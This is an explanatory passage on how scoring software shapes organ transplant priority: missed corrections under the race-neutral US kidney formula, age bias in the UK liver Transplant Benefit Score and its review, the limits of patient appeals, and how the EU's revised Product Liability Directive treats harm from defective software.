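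The correction still missed many people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 patients at one hospital who were eligible for it:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The number of patients who missed out because they lacked old blood tests was nearly as large as the number who gained waiting time. OPTN could have presumed that a Black patient with missing records had lost the median amount of time, for example, but that would have given some people time they had never lost. The policy also could not help anyone who never reached the waiting list. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, says the old formulas contributed to delays in referring Black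 patients to kidney specialists.

### The British liver score

The transplant authorities later concluded that an adjustment in the American formula was wrong. In Britain, patients and doctors have disagreed about what a liver score should measure.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its patients according to need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the UK's organ donation service, introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who die while their hearts are still beating. For most adults on the waiting list, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between how long the patient would be expected to live over the next five years with the liver and without it. The developers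 chose the five-year limit because they lacked data on longer survival.

The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a 65-year-old would live nine months without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a 30-year-old would live two and a half years without one and 35 years with one. A transplant would give the older patient about 11 extra years and the younger one more than 32. But when only the first five years count, the older patient gains four and a quarter years and the younger one two and a half, so the liver goes to the older patient.

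In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues add that predicted survival with a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients, so the score depends mainly on how soon someone would die without a transplant. They also found that a patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

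Researchers in Edinburgh later modelled the score using records from 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures showed no difference in the severity of their liver disease. Some older patients could score highly enough to make an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that highly.

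Waiting times changed in the same direction. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60 and were now waiting 156 days longer. The headline is misleading because the fourfold increase was in the gap between the age groups, not in the wait itself.

### NHSBT's reply

Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the service had to stop patients dying on the waiting list and give livers to those in most need. The service's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives this some support. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure fell to 6 percent in the scheme's first year, rose to 12 percent in the first year of the pandemic, and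 was 8 percent for people who joined in 2023/24. The move from regional to national sharing may explain part of the improvement.

Preventing deaths is a good reason to rank patients by urgency, and a young person who can safely wait two years may reasonably come second. But NHSBT's score was supposed to measure benefit, and its five-year limit leaves out most of the benefit to young patients. A count of deaths also leaves out the harm waiting does to people who survive it. One patient told the charity PSC Support about waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second year.

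NHSBT has changed the score before. The original version predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients who did not have cancer, so patients with cancer rarely received offers of livers. NHSBT updated the calculation in October 2022. It also found that an untested change in September 2019 had affected which patients the software put forward, and removed the change after eight days. Rerunning those eight days of offers would not have helped, because surgeons would already have transplanted the livers.

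### What patients could do about it

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, joined the liver transplant waiting list in 2021 and discovered by accident that a score would determine who got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, say that when she asked for explanations, health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how age affected the score from a web calculator built by a surgeon who had studied it. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal against it.

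A national panel hears appeals about whether someone may join the list, and it approved 128 of the 149 it received between 2011 and 2020. But only hospitals can appeal, and a successful appeal does not move a patient up the list. Doctors could help informally with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because these go to hospitals instead of named patients. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls these livers a lifeline for some of the people whom the score disadvantages.

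PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins early in adult life. In April 2025 it and six other patient groups responded to NHSBT's review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) asks NHSBT to publish the calculation after peer review, reconsider the weight given to age, and take account of patients' quality of life.

The review's draft report accepted much of this. According to PSC Support's reply that September, the draft recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, and proposed a tool for calculating scores and an appeals process for priority. PSC Support was alarmed to read that NHSBT had still not made some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier.

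Removing age would not be enough by itself, because if the score kept its five-year limit, a patient who could survive for several years without a transplant would still have little to gain under it. The draft's other main proposal, a score based on need that includes quality of life, would probably help younger patients more, though the review found no validated way to measure quality of life in this setting.

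Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the Edinburgh study, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. Patients also have a stronger role. NHS Blood and Transplant's (NHSBT) *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives votes on liver policy to the transplant hospitals and a representative for children, and lists no patient member. According to the bulletin, NHSBT has since recruited patient partners to all such groups, which can no longer hold valid meetings without them. The bulletin does not mention whether these partners can vote.

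### Moving one patient up moves another down

Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". An adjustment for a single patient also disadvantages others. Suppose Leonard has waited three years and Grace Lind, another invented patient, has waited four. When his hospital restores his 16 months, he moves ahead of her, and if they are otherwise equal, he gets the next suitable kidney. Nobody notifies Grace, because nobody has made a decision about her, and she has no way to object.

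ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that Khazanchi's study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among candidates who were not Black. Some of them may still have missed out on a kidney. The study included 56,344 Black candidates and 124,970 others. If every additional kidney would otherwise have gone to the larger group, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 others, which would be hard to detect.

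Grace's loss is easier to justify than that of an older liver patient, since Grace was ahead of Leonard only because of a formula that nobody now defends. An older patient who drops down the liver list under a new score will lose her place because the people in charge have decided to give more weight to years of life, or to the misery of a long wait, not because they are correcting an agreed error. She should have a say in that decision, but none of the seven groups that responded together seems to exist specifically for older patients.

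Individual appeals therefore work well for correcting a wrong blood test, but they are a poor way to change priorities. A reviewer who hears from Sarah Meredith, but not from the patients who would wait longer if she succeeded, will naturally want to help her. If NHSBT introduces appeals about priority, patients with articulate doctors may move ahead of equally ill patients without them.

The existing panel partly represents other patients on the list. Each of the seven liver transplant hospitals has one vote, but the hospital bringing an adult's appeal cannot use its own, so the doctors who decide have patients of their own waiting for the same livers. They still approve most appeals. An appeals body for priority could also include a lay member to speak for people on the list, and could publish how many exceptions it grants and to whom. Before changing the score itself, NHSBT could run the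 new version on past patients and publish which groups would have waited longer.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Compensating one patient need not harm another, because money is less scarce than livers. But claims are hard to prove when a company holds the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to make this easier, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Covington (2025) notes that the directive covers AI and other software, and that people can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

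Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. A patient whose scanning software missed a tumour has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but she might obtain the software's test results this way.

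The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

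The first presumption could have mattered in a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*, where crash data was missing but the judge did not treat the defect as proved. Under the directive, a product is presumed defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose such data, and the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer hid it on purpose.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so if software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, they cannot use the directive just to recover the money. Rosa would probably have no claim even if she fell while waiting for care, because a nurse's typing error is not a defect in the software. A patient who waited too long for a liver would have to show that the score was defective, not just that she disagreed with its priorities, and that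 a better score would have got her a transplant in time.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. An award of compensation under the directive does not require the company to repair the software. Repeated awards would give it a financial reason to make the repair, but one award, like one successful appeal, can leave the fault in place for everyone else.

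The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. A car or scanner sold earlier generally stays under the old law. According to *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, but the directive does not bind the rest of the UK.

Many countries have been slow to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June, six months before the deadline, that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports uneven progress and forecasts differences in procedural requirements, which could include how claimants get evidence. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient generally cannot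 enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.
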